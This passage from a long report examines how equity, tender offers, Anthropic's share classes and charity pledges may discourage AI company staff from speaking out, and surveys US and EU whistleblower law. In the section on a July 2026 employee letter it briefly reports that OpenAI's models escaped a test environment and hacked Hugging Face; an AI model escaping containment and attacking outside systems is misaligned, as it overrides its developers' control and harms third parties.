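An employee's ordinary interest as a shareholder may even become stronger, because she can now watch the price all day, whereas she would have seen a new one only every few months while the company was private. Anthropic's shares closed 17.1% above the offer price on their first day, at about $97, and fell as much as 10% before trading opened the next morning. Someone with 100,000 shares would have lost up to $970,000 on paper overnight. A researcher deciding whether to publish a warning, like her colleagues, can now imagine quite precisely how it would affect her savings.

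### Shares promised to charity

Many Anthropic employees have pledged some of their shares to charity, and the company matches these pledges with its own shares. It gives three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer staff, according to a TechCrunch report summarised in UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*.

Anthropic reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September 2026. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion and that the company might add about $53 billion. If those estimates are right, the company would add about $2.30 for every dollar pledged, which implies that longer-serving staff made about two-thirds of the pledges by value.

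The match could also give Anthropic leverage over staff. An employee who plans to give most of her earnings away may care more about losing a three-for-one match than about losing her own money. She would have a strong reason to stay if resigning before the transfer cancelled the match, and to keep quiet if public criticism did. There is no report of either condition, and Anthropic treats the existing pledges as obligations in its filing. But a donor thinking of leaving would want to read the terms closely.

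Pledging shares also leaves the donor with an interest in their price. Suppose an employee has pledged $10 million of shares with a three-for-one match. If the price falls by 10% before the transfer, charities lose $4 million, counting the match. Even if she gains nothing personally from a high price, she may hesitate to publish something that would lower it, out of concern for the people the money would help. This motive is harder for her to discount than greed because it looks like a good reason to stay silent.

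The recipients may face the same problem. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the money will go to AI safety research and to groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good. Some of the organisations best placed to criticise Anthropic could come to rely on donations whose size depends on its share price. The co-founders have also pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL. Donors could reduce the problem by selling the shares soon after giving them and spreading the grants over many years.

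### The employees' Class E shares

The pledges reportedly also decide how many votes employees have. On listing, Anthropic created a class of stock for its staff, called Class E. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its listing, says that the company will issue Class E shares to employees other than the co-founders, and that the shares carry votes "only on certain limited matters" and have no economic rights. Because employees cannot make money from these shares, the company cannot pressure them by threatening the shares' value.

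thezvi, who went through the filing closely, describes the number of Class E shares as "almost entirely proportional" to the shares that employees have pledged to charity. The filing's opening summary neither confirms nor contradicts this. Under such a rule, someone who has pledged 400,000 shares gets about 100 times as many votes as a colleague who has pledged 4,000. An employee who needs the money for her family and pledges nothing gets few votes or none, even if she leads a safety team. Early employees, who received their equity when it was cheap, would dominate.

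The effect of those votes depends on two other special share classes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, holds the single Class T share and uses it to elect most of the board. The co-founders jointly control the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. If most of the co-founders cannot agree how to vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the ordinary shareholders' votes, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

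thezvi concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, puts it more cautiously and says that Class E votes on "specified protections". The two readings are compatible if the protections in question are the trust's own powers. The filing's summary says that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors, which leaves room for exceptions but does not name any. It supports the limited vote, then, while the power to overrule the trust rests on thezvi's reading of the detailed terms.

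If thezvi is right, Anthropic has given its employees a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff used against their board in November 2023. Anthropic's employees could vote instead of threatening to resign, but they would need the founders' support. Giving the votes to people who have pledged their shares should reduce the influence of personal greed, since the biggest voters have promised to give away the most. But they would still want the share price to be high when the charities receive the shares. If the trust's directors delayed a profitable but risky model, they could come into conflict with the voting staff, who would have billions of dollars in donations at stake.

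Employees may also lose these votes when they leave. The filing's summary suggests this by describing Class E as stock for employees, but does not say so explicitly. The founders have a similar rule, since only "continuing" founders decide how to vote the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If employees do lose their votes, someone who resigns over safety gives up her formal say and leaves the decision to colleagues who were less worried. She loses no money by giving up her vote, but if she cares about how the company behaves, she could reasonably see it as a reason to stay.

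Employees who stay may also lose their votes. Class E expires when Class F does, thezvi reports, and Lichtenberg writes that Class F ends once the number of founders in their joint company, originally seven, has stayed below three for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, so employees would lose their votes just as the founders' departure left the trust as the most powerful body in the company.

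## How often has equity been used against critics, and does it keep staff silent?

OpenAI has threatened people's equity in writing, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have had the power to decide who could sell shares. But there is no known case of either company cancelling a critic's vested equity or excluding a critic from a share sale. The companies may have chosen not to, or they may never have had to act because hardly anyone defied them.

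### The documented cases

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit that helps AI company staff who want to raise concerns, has published the closest thing to a list of cases across companies. It reviewed more than 70 cases and chose 22, six involving named people and 16 in which insiders spoke anonymously to journalists. Its summary mentions a threat to equity in only one of the 22, the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked about $2 million by AIWI's estimate.

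The list also covers disclosures at xAI, Google and Meta. But AIWI chose its cases based on the safety concerns people raised, so it could easily have missed pressure through equity. The number of such cases at those companies is unknown.

| What the company did | Known cases | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled a critic's vested equity | None at OpenAI or Anthropic | Fair for OpenAI up to May 2024, because the known refusals to sign fit its denial. For Anthropic, it rests on the company's own account, which no former employee seems to have contradicted |
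| Kept someone out of share sales for criticising it or refusing to sign | None confirmed at OpenAI or Anthropic | Weak, because a company can leave someone out without giving a reason |
| Threatened equity in writing | One company, OpenAI. At least two people refused to sign and faced the threat individually, and its standard exit papers may have carried it to hundreds | Strong: signed contracts, letters and emails |
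| Gave some holders worse terms | One company, OpenAI: lower limits for former staff in at least two early tender offers, and a smaller guarantee in December 2024 | Strong, but the terms applied to former staff in general, critics or not |
| Had discretion it could have used against a critic | Two companies: OpenAI, and Anthropic until its listing | Strong evidence of the power, none of an intention to use it on critics |
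| Any of these at xAI, Google DeepMind or Meta | Unknown | AIWI's summary describes none, but AIWI did not select cases for this |

The written threats look rare if we count companies and common if we count people, because OpenAI put the threat in its standard paperwork.

The closest known case of a critic losing equity is Leopold Aschenbrenner's, although he and OpenAI disagree about why it fired him. None of his equity had vested, so the company had nothing to claw back. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that OpenAI employs most of its staff at will, so it can generally fire them without giving a reason, and that those it fires could lose lucrative future payouts. A company can therefore punish a critic on its staff by firing them, without using a clawback clause, and outsiders would see the lost equity as a normal result of losing a job.

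### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and announced it on X, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years training models at the two companies and had moved to safety research only a week earlier, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. He told Mills that Anthropic's employees have to stay for six months before any of their equity vests, and he left after four months.

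If his grant vested evenly over four years, he would have earned an eighth of it by staying two more months, until early November. On an $8 million grant, like the one in the earlier example, that would have been $1 million. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, so he could have started selling soon afterwards. According to the Free Press Journal, he said the financial cost barely affected his decision.

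Some people will give up a large grant to speak freely, as Coxon did. But he still held equity in OpenAI, where he had worked for over two years, so he was not giving up his only financial stake in the industry. It is not clear how much that equity was worth or whether he had already sold some. A colleague with no other savings would have faced a harder choice.

He also risked his OpenAI equity by criticising the company by name, since he presumably still needed its permission to sell. Anthropic had no shares to withhold from him because he had given them up by leaving. OpenAI's August 2026 tender offer came before his resignation. If OpenAI holds another and he meets the usual conditions, whether it lets him sell would be a useful test of how it treats critics.

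Many of his colleagues seem to have shared his views without saying so publicly. "It's what we've all been saying," one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, according to a New York Times article republished by The Irish Times in September 2026. Others soon spoke publicly while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he saw a more than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said AI companies needed to slow down. Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he feared AI would kill everyone.

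Their equity terms presumably did not change that week, so equity alone cannot explain why they spoke when they did. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for AI regulation, told the newspaper that people had been afraid of seeming too alarmist. Coxon's post, which got over 115 million views, made such opinions much less unusual.

However, it may also have eased fears about equity, because punishing one critic among many attracts more attention than quietly punishing a lone dissenter. Hubinger and the others were also giving opinions about the dangers of AI in general. An employee who revealed a specific safety failure at her own company would be taking a bigger risk, so their example is little evidence of whether she would do it.

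### The letter of July 2026

Six weeks before Coxon resigned, over 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that AI development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The statement came days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. One version of the statement lists 1,171 signatories, and thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* gave the number as 1,224 the day after the statement was released.

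Most of the people who signed this safety letter presumably held equity, but they were hardly defying their employers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and of Meta's Superintelligence Lab (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*). Anthropic publicly supported the letter. OpenAI also agreed that it might be necessary to pace development (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with their chief executive, so they had little reason to fear for their shares.

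The request was also fairly easy for a shareholder to support. As thezvi points out, the signatories asked the US government to help prepare ways of coordinating a slowdown. They did not ask for an immediate one, despite Gold's headline. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and investors to its rivals, but each company has less to lose if they all slow down together. The statement also did not criticise any company, so we can't infer from it whether the signatories would have signed one that did.

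Google and Meta gave their staff somewhat less support. Meta declined to comment to Gold, and Google told Metz and Ghaffary only that it was committed to developing AI safely. The signatures of Google and Meta staff are therefore slightly better evidence of independence, although Meta employees could see a senior colleague's name on the list.

The missing signatures are even harder to interpret. Anthropic alone had 5,300 employees by the end of September, so most people at these companies did not sign. Some may have worried about their equity, but others probably never saw the letter, disagreed with it or disliked petitions.

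### Stock options and accounting fraud

The best-known statistical evidence comes from companies accused of misreporting their accounts. Call and colleagues studied 784 shareholder class actions against 663 companies between 1996 and 2011. They compared option grants to ordinary staff at these companies with grants at companies that faced no such accusation. They also looked at whether an employee had blown the whistle to regulators or the press. Posner (2016) summarises the main figures.

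| Companies | Options granted to ordinary staff, as a share of all company stock |
|---|---|
| Accused companies, before the misreporting | 2.17% |
| Accused companies, during the misreporting | 2.49% |
| Accused companies, after discovery | 1.67% |
| Companies not accused | 1.62% |
| Accused companies with a whistleblower, during the misreporting | 1.37% |
| Accused companies without one, during the misreporting | 2.44% |

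Companies without a whistleblower had granted 78% more options than companies with one. Their employees also held more options in total, covering 6.14% of the company's stock compared with 3.47%. (The figures for companies with and without whistleblowers must come from a slightly different sample, since both are below the 2.49% average for accused companies.)

In Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School* (2016), Shivaram Rajgopal, one of the researchers, says that even a small increase in stock-based incentives can make employees less likely to report wrongdoing. The researchers are more cautious in the paper itself, where they call the evidence "circumstantial" because they could not observe why any employee had kept quiet. In a published response, Sloan also found the results "puzzling in several respects".

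The amounts per employee are puzzlingly small. At a company worth $1 billion with 5,000 employees, the gap between 1.37% and 2.44% is worth $10.7 million in stock, or about $2,100 per employee, and options on that stock are usually worth less than the stock itself. That gives the average employee little reason to hide a fraud, although the few who know about it may hold much more. Another possibility is that companies with secretive or overconfident managers both grant more options and discourage complaints in other ways.

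The study also missed frauds that never led to a lawsuit. If options kept some of those hidden, the study could have understated the effect. Because SEC rewards for whistleblowers took effect only in August 2011, the study provides little evidence about how people behave when they could earn a reward for reporting.

The amounts at AI companies are hundreds of times larger. Nearly all of Anthropic's employees reportedly held over $1 million in shares after the listing. If options worth a few thousand dollars can discourage whistleblowing, shares worth millions could have a much stronger effect. But they could also give employees enough money to do without the job, so the size of the effect at AI companies is hard to estimate from this study.

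*How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* describes an experiment with 211 managers, which varied whether their options would vest soon and whether the market price was above or below the exercise price. Among managers whose options were about to vest, those with valuable options were more willing to report a fraud than those with worthless ones. If options close to vesting simply kept people silent, those with valuable options should have been less willing to report.

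One explanation is that valuable options gave people more reason to stop the damage early. Another is that some planned to sell first and report afterwards, which would be illegal insider trading. Half of the employees in the study who held options said they would sell if they discovered fraud and had the chance. An OpenAI employee waiting for a tender offer usually cannot sell, so she might behave differently. The study is also a draft marked as undergoing substantial revision, and it measured what people said they would do, which can differ from what they do when their own money is at stake.

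### How often whistleblowers face retaliation

Equity is only one of many things a whistleblower can lose. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 15 industries from 1978 to 2020. Between 57% and 67% of these whistleblowers faced retaliation, depending on what happened in cases with incomplete information. Between 20% and 30% lost their jobs unfairly, and speaking out harmed the careers of 43% to 57%.

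Fear of retaliation was a deterrent in at least 43% of the cases. But everyone in the sample eventually spoke, so it leaves out people whom fear silenced completely. The lists also favour successful and famous cases. Retaliation can make a case famous, so an ordinary whistleblower may face a lower risk of retaliation than these figures suggest.

The study is less informative about equity. About 43% of the cases involved government organisations, which have no shares to give their staff. Beri and Baker did not list loss of equity as a separate deterrent. The closest deterrent they listed was worry about how the disclosure would affect the organisation, which they found in only two of the 30 cases. At least 87% of the whistleblowers had a moral motive, so they may have cared less about money than colleagues who kept quiet.

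### What surveys have asked AI company staff

No published survey seems to measure how many AI company employees fear losing equity if they speak out. AIWI's first survey of staff at leading AI companies covered other barriers. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, said in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, that 55% of respondents did not know about the whistleblowing policy their company claimed to have. Over 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers, and about half had little confidence in their ability to judge whether a risk was serious.

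AIWI recruited many respondents through its own network, so they may not be typical. But their answers suggest reasons for silence that better share-sale rules would not remove. A researcher who doesn't know whether her concern is serious, or whom to tell, may stay quiet even if her equity is safe.

AIWI has since launched another survey, developed with Coventry University, that includes questions about barriers to speaking up. It is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI plans to publish a report but does not appear to have done so yet. It says it will not compare companies, and respondents do not have to name their employer, so the results may not show whether OpenAI's staff worry more about their equity than Google's do.

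### Why silence is hard to measure

Suppose 50 people at each of two companies know of a safety problem worth publicising, and ten speak out at each. The other 40 stay quiet at the first company because they dislike publicity, and at the second because they want to protect their equity. If neither company punishes anyone, a journalist will count ten critics and no retaliation at both.

Secret agreements can also hide threats. OpenAI made departing staff keep the terms of their exit agreements secret, so a table of known cases drawn up in April 2024 would probably have shown no written threats. Another company could be using similar terms now. Milder punishments are even harder to detect. An insider quoted in AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal for reporting a concern internally. Someone left out of a share sale may not be able to tell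 whether it was a punishment.

We also can't learn much about silent employees by asking those who spoke out, who are likely to be richer, less interested in money or more worried about AI than their colleagues. Coxon says that money barely figured in his decision, and he may be right about himself, but people whose decision did depend on money are much less likely to give interviews.

An anonymous survey could reduce this problem by using a list experiment, a method for asking sensitive questions. Researchers randomly split respondents into two groups. Each person in the first group sees four harmless statements and reports only how many are true of them. Those in the second group see the same four and a fifth, such as "I have kept quiet about a safety concern to protect my equity". If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.1, about 20% of the second group probably counted the fifth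 statement. The researchers usually cannot tell which people did.

This takes a large sample, though. With 200 people in each group, the 20% estimate could easily be off by 20 percentage points (assuming people's answers have a standard deviation of about one). Koch thinks that only a few thousand people worldwide are well placed to see the most serious AI risks, so even a successful survey might give only a rough answer.

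### Do staff with tradable stock speak more freely?

Google and Meta pay staff partly in shares, which they can sell on the stock exchange once the shares vest, subject to insider-trading rules. This means neither company can stop a former employee from selling by leaving her out of a tender offer. A Google employee also has less reason to worry about the share price when she criticises an AI product, because Google's parent company, Alphabet, earns most of its money from advertising.

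There are hints that this makes people freer to speak. In 2024, current and former AI company staff signed *Right to Warn*, an open letter asking for better ways to raise concerns about risks. Besides Kokotajlo, AIWI lists six publicly known signatories and describes only one, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, as a current employee. The four from OpenAI had all left. Mills also mentions researchers who resigned from Google over safety after years of work, presumably once their stock had vested. But the numbers are very small, and Google differs from OpenAI in many other ways.

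Tradable stock doesn't protect a person's job or unvested shares either. According to AIWI, Google pushed out Timnit Gebru, who studied AI ethics there, after executives blocked publication of her research. In September 2026, employees spoke out at Anthropic and OpenAI as well as at Google DeepMind.

The closest experimental evidence comes from *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers’ Decisions* (Rose, Brink and Norman, 2018), which compared managers paid in restricted stock with managers paid in unrestricted stock. When large rewards for whistleblowing were available, restricted stock could make managers more likely to report wrongdoing. Without such rewards, it could make whistleblowing systems less effective. An AI researcher who publishes a safety warning usually gets no reward, so her position is closer to that of the managers who were offered none. However,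 the participants were not AI staff, and the experiment did not test what happens when an employer can choose who may sell.

Anthropic's listing offers a better test, because many of the same people will have held both kinds of stock. If fear of losing access to share sales kept them quiet, public criticism should increase as their shares come out of lock-up during 2027, especially from former employees. Comparing this with criticism from OpenAI staff over the same period, for as long as OpenAI remains private, would help to separate the effect of the listing from events that alarm people at both companies, such as the Hugging Face hack. But so few employees speak publicly that two or three resignations at either company could change the result.

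## What does the law already prohibit?

US law protects people who report illegal conduct to the authorities much better than it protects people who warn the public about conduct that is legal but dangerous. Legislators wrote most retaliation rules with dismissal in mind, so it is often unclear whether a company may punish a critic by excluding her from a share sale.

### Agreements that discourage reports to the SEC

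The rule that applies most directly to exit papers is the SEC's Rule 21F-17. Under it, no person may "take any action to impede an individual" from telling SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law, and that includes threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*).

Private companies have to obey the rule too. The SEC (2023) announced a $225,000 penalty against Monolith Resources, a private energy company whose separation agreements made some departing staff give up any reward for whistleblowing. The rule also protects people who aren't employees. Mondaq's *SEC and CFTC Step Up Enforcement of Whistleblower Protection in Confidentiality Agreements* describes a case about a share purchase agreement with outside investors, in which a federal judge held that the rule covers "any individual".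 Tender offer paperwork would presumably break the rule if it made sellers promise not to go to the SEC.

A company can also break the rule without punishing anyone. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026) involved about 148 departing employees who waived whistleblower awards in return for severance pay. The SEC knew of no case in which Foot Locker had enforced the waiver or the waiver had stopped anyone from reporting, and the company had begun removing the clause before the SEC contacted it. OpenAI's exit papers contained a similar waiver, so its defence that it never cancelled anyone's equity would not help it much under this rule. However, Foot Locker settled without admitting the findings, and the order does not bind other companies.

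Enforcement is the rule's weak point. Only the SEC can sue under it, according to Practical Law's *Expert Q&A*, and *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, reports that the agency has given such cases less emphasis. Foot Locker paid $148,000, which Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) calculates as $1,000 per agreement and calls a significant decrease from many earlier penalties. If 500 people signed OpenAI's papers, the same rate would mean a fine of $500,000. OpenAI could easily pay that, and the person who reported the papers would get no reward, because the SEC pays whistleblowers only when penalties exceed $1 million.

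### The 2024 complaint about OpenAI

In June 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC about OpenAI's agreements with its staff. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) made public a follow-up letter they sent to the agency's chair on 1 July. They alleged that OpenAI had made staff waive their right to whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. They also alleged that its non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.

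The allegation about consent is hard to reconcile with the exit papers Vox published, which let people inform government agencies. But the complaint also covered employment and non-disclosure agreements, so the whistleblowers may have meant one of those.

They asked the SEC to make OpenAI hand over every employment, severance and investor agreement with a non-disclosure clause, and to fine the company for each improper agreement. They also wanted OpenAI to tell all past and current staff that they could report violations anonymously. Their lawyer added in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (Kohn, 2024) that the complaint sought an investigation of any misconduct that the agreements might have deterred people from revealing.

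OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. The reply did not address the allegations about awards and prior consent. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, then wrote to Altman about the agreements. His staff had asked for copies in July and had not received them by the start of August, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). OpenAI told the newspaper that it had since updated its documents.

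Five other senators asked OpenAI, in the Office of Senator Brian Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI*, to commit to removing any provision it could use to penalise public critics, such as its power to stop them selling shares in tender offers. OpenAI promised in reply not to enforce non-disparagement agreements, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported. It also repeated that it would not cancel vested equity, but did not answer the question about tender offers.

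Kohn told the Post that the SEC had responded to the complaint. No investigation or penalty appears to have become public since, but the SEC seldom confirms investigations, so this reveals little about how strong the complaint is. The SEC usually has five years to seek civil penalties, so it could act until 2029 on documents from early 2024.

### Retaliation against people who report fraud

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 forbids employers, whether private or publicly traded, from firing, threatening or discriminating against someone for informing the SEC. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the act protects only people who have gone to the SEC, so it does not cover an employee who is fired after complaining only to her manager.

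The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers complaints to a manager, as well as to a federal agency or Congress. But its employment protections apply only to listed companies and others that must file public reports with the SEC. Anthropic's staff gained these protections when the company listed, but OpenAI's staff do not have them yet. An employee has 180 days to file a complaint with the Department of Labor. She does not have to prove that her employer meant to retaliate, only that her report contributed to its decision.

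Neither law protects safety warnings as such. An employee would have to connect the danger to a possible fraud or breach of securities rules, for example by showing that the company told investors a model had passed a test it had failed.

Both laws forbid discrimination in the "terms and conditions of employment". A current employee could plausibly argue that this includes share sales, since they let her turn part of her pay into cash. The argument is harder for someone who left two years ago. The Labor Department counts former employees as employees under Sarbanes-Oxley, but she would still have to persuade a judge that a new share sale is a condition of her old job.

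A much broader criminal provision of Sarbanes-Oxley forbids any harmful action against someone in retaliation for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal crime. It applies to private companies and is not limited to employment, so it could cover retaliation through a share sale. Whistleblower Network News reported that lawyers for the OpenAI whistleblowers cited it. But only prosecutors can enforce it, and they would have to prove intent to retaliate.

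### Severance terms and secrecy clauses

US labour law gives most private-sector employees the right to act together over pay and working conditions. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces this law, ruled in *McLaren Macomb* that an employer breaks it merely by offering a severance agreement with broad secrecy and non-disparagement terms. The Board had taken the opposite view in 2020, so the ruling may not last. The law does not protect supervisors and managers, who include the heads of most safety teams. It also does not usually cover concerns about a model's danger to the public, because that danger is not usually a working condition.

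California restricts these clauses more directly. Since 2022, an employer there may not use a separation agreement to stop someone from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, and a non-disparagement clause that covers workplace conditions must state this exception. Employees must have at least five business days to consult a lawyer, which OpenAI's seven-day deadline would usually have given them. The law protects disclosures to journalists as well as to regulators, but only about conduct that the employee has reason to believe is unlawful.

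Debevoise also points to state laws on retaliation. California's Labor Code protects employees who tell an agency or a manager about a suspected breach of any state or federal law. New York's Labor Law also covers former employees, and it protects reports of conduct that poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" even if the conduct is legal. But the report must go to a supervisor or a public body, so speaking to a newspaper is not protected.

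### California's SB 53

SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, added a whistleblower chapter to the Labor Code (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). It has been in force since 1 January 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*). Anthropic supported the bill and two technology industry groups opposed it, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

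The law prohibits AI developers from adopting rules or contracts that prevent a covered employee from reporting certain dangers or punish her for doing so. She can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over her or the power to fix the problem. A contract that made her equity depend on not reporting these dangers to the attorney general would be illegal. A policy that excluded employees from tender offers if they had made such reports probably would be too.

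A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This excludes most staff, including many engineers who might notice a danger while doing other work, and the definition does not mention former employees. Jacob Coxon moved to safety research only a week before he resigned from Anthropic, so he may not have qualified for most of his time there. Even if he had, the law does not protect public statements, so it would not have covered his posts on X.

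The danger must also be very large. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a model evading its developer's or user's control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. A researcher who finds that a chatbot gives detailed help with making a pathogen could qualify, but one who finds that it worsens many users' depression probably could not.

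She can also report breaches of the rest of SB 53. Large developers must publish a safety framework, as Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains, and must follow it, which makes promises that were once voluntary legally binding. If a company promises a test in its framework and its managers skip it, a covered employee can report the breach without showing that a catastrophe was likely.

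Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share summaries with officers and directors every quarter, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). An employee who sues successfully can recover her legal fees, CalMatters reports. Once she shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

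### The European Union

EU whistleblower law is broader. It covers former workers and shareholders, and since August 2026 it has applied to reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. Its definition of retaliation includes omissions, so it fits well when a company doesn't invite an employee to a share sale. It also protects public statements if the authorities have failed to act on a report or the public faces an imminent danger. However, the report must concern a breach of EU law, and the rules are more useful to staff in the companies' Dublin offices than to employees in San Francisco, who would find it hard to rely on them.

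### Bills and executive action in Washington

The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill some of the American gaps. It would protect current and former staff who report a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if the company had broken no law. Senator Chuck Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced it on 15 May 2025 (the U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025)). His office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists 22 groups in favour. In July 2026 the bill was still in its first Senate committee, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

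The federal government has also tried to weaken state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed ten-year moratorium on them in July 2025, but that December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, and he asked for legislation to override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Congress does not appear to have passed an override. An override would put SB 53 at risk, but California's general employment laws would probably survive because they are not about AI.

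### How the rules compare

| Rule | Who can rely on it | Protected disclosure | Does it cover exclusion from a share sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone, though only the SEC can sue | Securities violations, to the SEC | Yes, if the company uses it to deter reports |
| Dodd-Frank | Employees of private and listed companies | Securities violations, to the SEC | Plausibly for current staff, doubtful for former staff |
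| Sarbanes-Oxley employment rules | Staff of listed companies | Fraud or breaches of SEC rules, to a manager, agency or Congress | Plausibly for current staff, doubtful for former staff |
| Federal labour law | Employees who are not supervisors | Pay and working conditions, including in public | Plausibly for current staff |
| California's limits on secrecy clauses | Current and departing employees | Unlawful acts in the workplace, to anyone | No, only the clause itself |
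| California's general retaliation law | Employees | Any breach of law, to an agency or manager | Plausibly for current staff |
| New York's retaliation law | Current and former employees | Breaches of law or serious public dangers, to a manager or public body | Unclear |
| SB 53 | Employees with safety duties | Catastrophic risks or breaches of SB 53, to a manager or the authorities | Probably for current staff |
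| EU whistleblower law | Current and former workers, shareholders | Breaches of EU law, in public only under certain conditions | Probably |

### A former employee who criticises lawful conduct in public

Suppose the example employee, who left with $5 million of vested equity, tells a newspaper that her old company tests its models too hastily, and the company has broken no law. None of the US rules in the table would stop it from excluding her from the next tender offer, even if it told her exactly why. The constitutional right to free speech wouldn't stop it either, because that right restrains only the government.

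Her best protection would be whatever the company has promised. A court might hold OpenAI to its 2024 promise not to enforce non-disparagement clauses, especially if she had relied on it. But OpenAI has made no similar promise about access to share sales.

Her position improves slightly if the company skipped a test that its published framework required. That would breach SB 53, so California's limits on secrecy clauses would probably let her reveal it despite any non-disparagement agreement. SB 53's whistleblower chapter still would not protect her from exclusion, because she is a former employee and went to a newspaper.

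### An employee who reports a violation to a regulator

Suppose a current employee has documents showing that the company misled investors about a failed safety test. If she takes them to the SEC, Dodd-Frank forbids the company from firing her for it. The Defend Trade Secrets Act also protects her from trade-secret claims if she gives the documents in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law.

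She could also earn a whistleblower reward from the SEC, which pays 10% to 30% of what it collects. A $50 million penalty could bring her $5 million to $15 million, at least as much as her vested equity. But a reward that large is unlikely. The agency awarded only $60 million to all whistleblowers in the 2025 financial year, according to Debevoise.

She should probably contact the SEC before any journalist. Judge Rogers describes a man who gave the news media information that the SEC later used to win a case. He applied for an award, and the dispute over it reached a federal appeals court. He has since asked for more time to petition the Supreme Court, which suggests that he lost.

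If she had left before making her report, the law would still protect the report but would give her much weaker protection against being excluded from a later tender offer. The SEC could argue that punishing one person impedes others from coming forward, but she could not bring that case herself.

### A former employee left out without explanation

In the third case, the former employee has occasionally criticised the company and learns from old colleagues that a tender offer has closed without her. Buyers of a listed company's shares must open a tender offer to every holder of the same class, but that rule does not apply to private companies. She would have to show why she was left out.

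This would be difficult even under a law that forbade retaliation, because companies often exclude former staff from share sales. Her case would be much stronger if the company had invited every former employee except her.

She might do better with a contract claim. Courts in Delaware, whose law governs many of these agreements, expect a company to use its discretion in good faith. But if the contract gives the company "sole and absolute discretion", she would probably need evidence of bad faith, such as an email about her interviews. She may also have agreed to private arbitration in which the loser pays the winner's legal fees.

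Even if she proved her case, she might win little. She still owns the shares she wanted to sell, and if their price has risen since the offer, the company can argue that excluding her from the sale left her better off.

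## Which safeguards have been proposed, and what would each prevent?

A former employee who publicly criticises lawful conduct has to rely mainly on her old company's promises for protection. In June 2024 a group of AI company staff set out the promises they wanted. Another kind of safeguard would reduce what staff stand to lose by speaking out, whatever the company does.

### The Right to Warn letter

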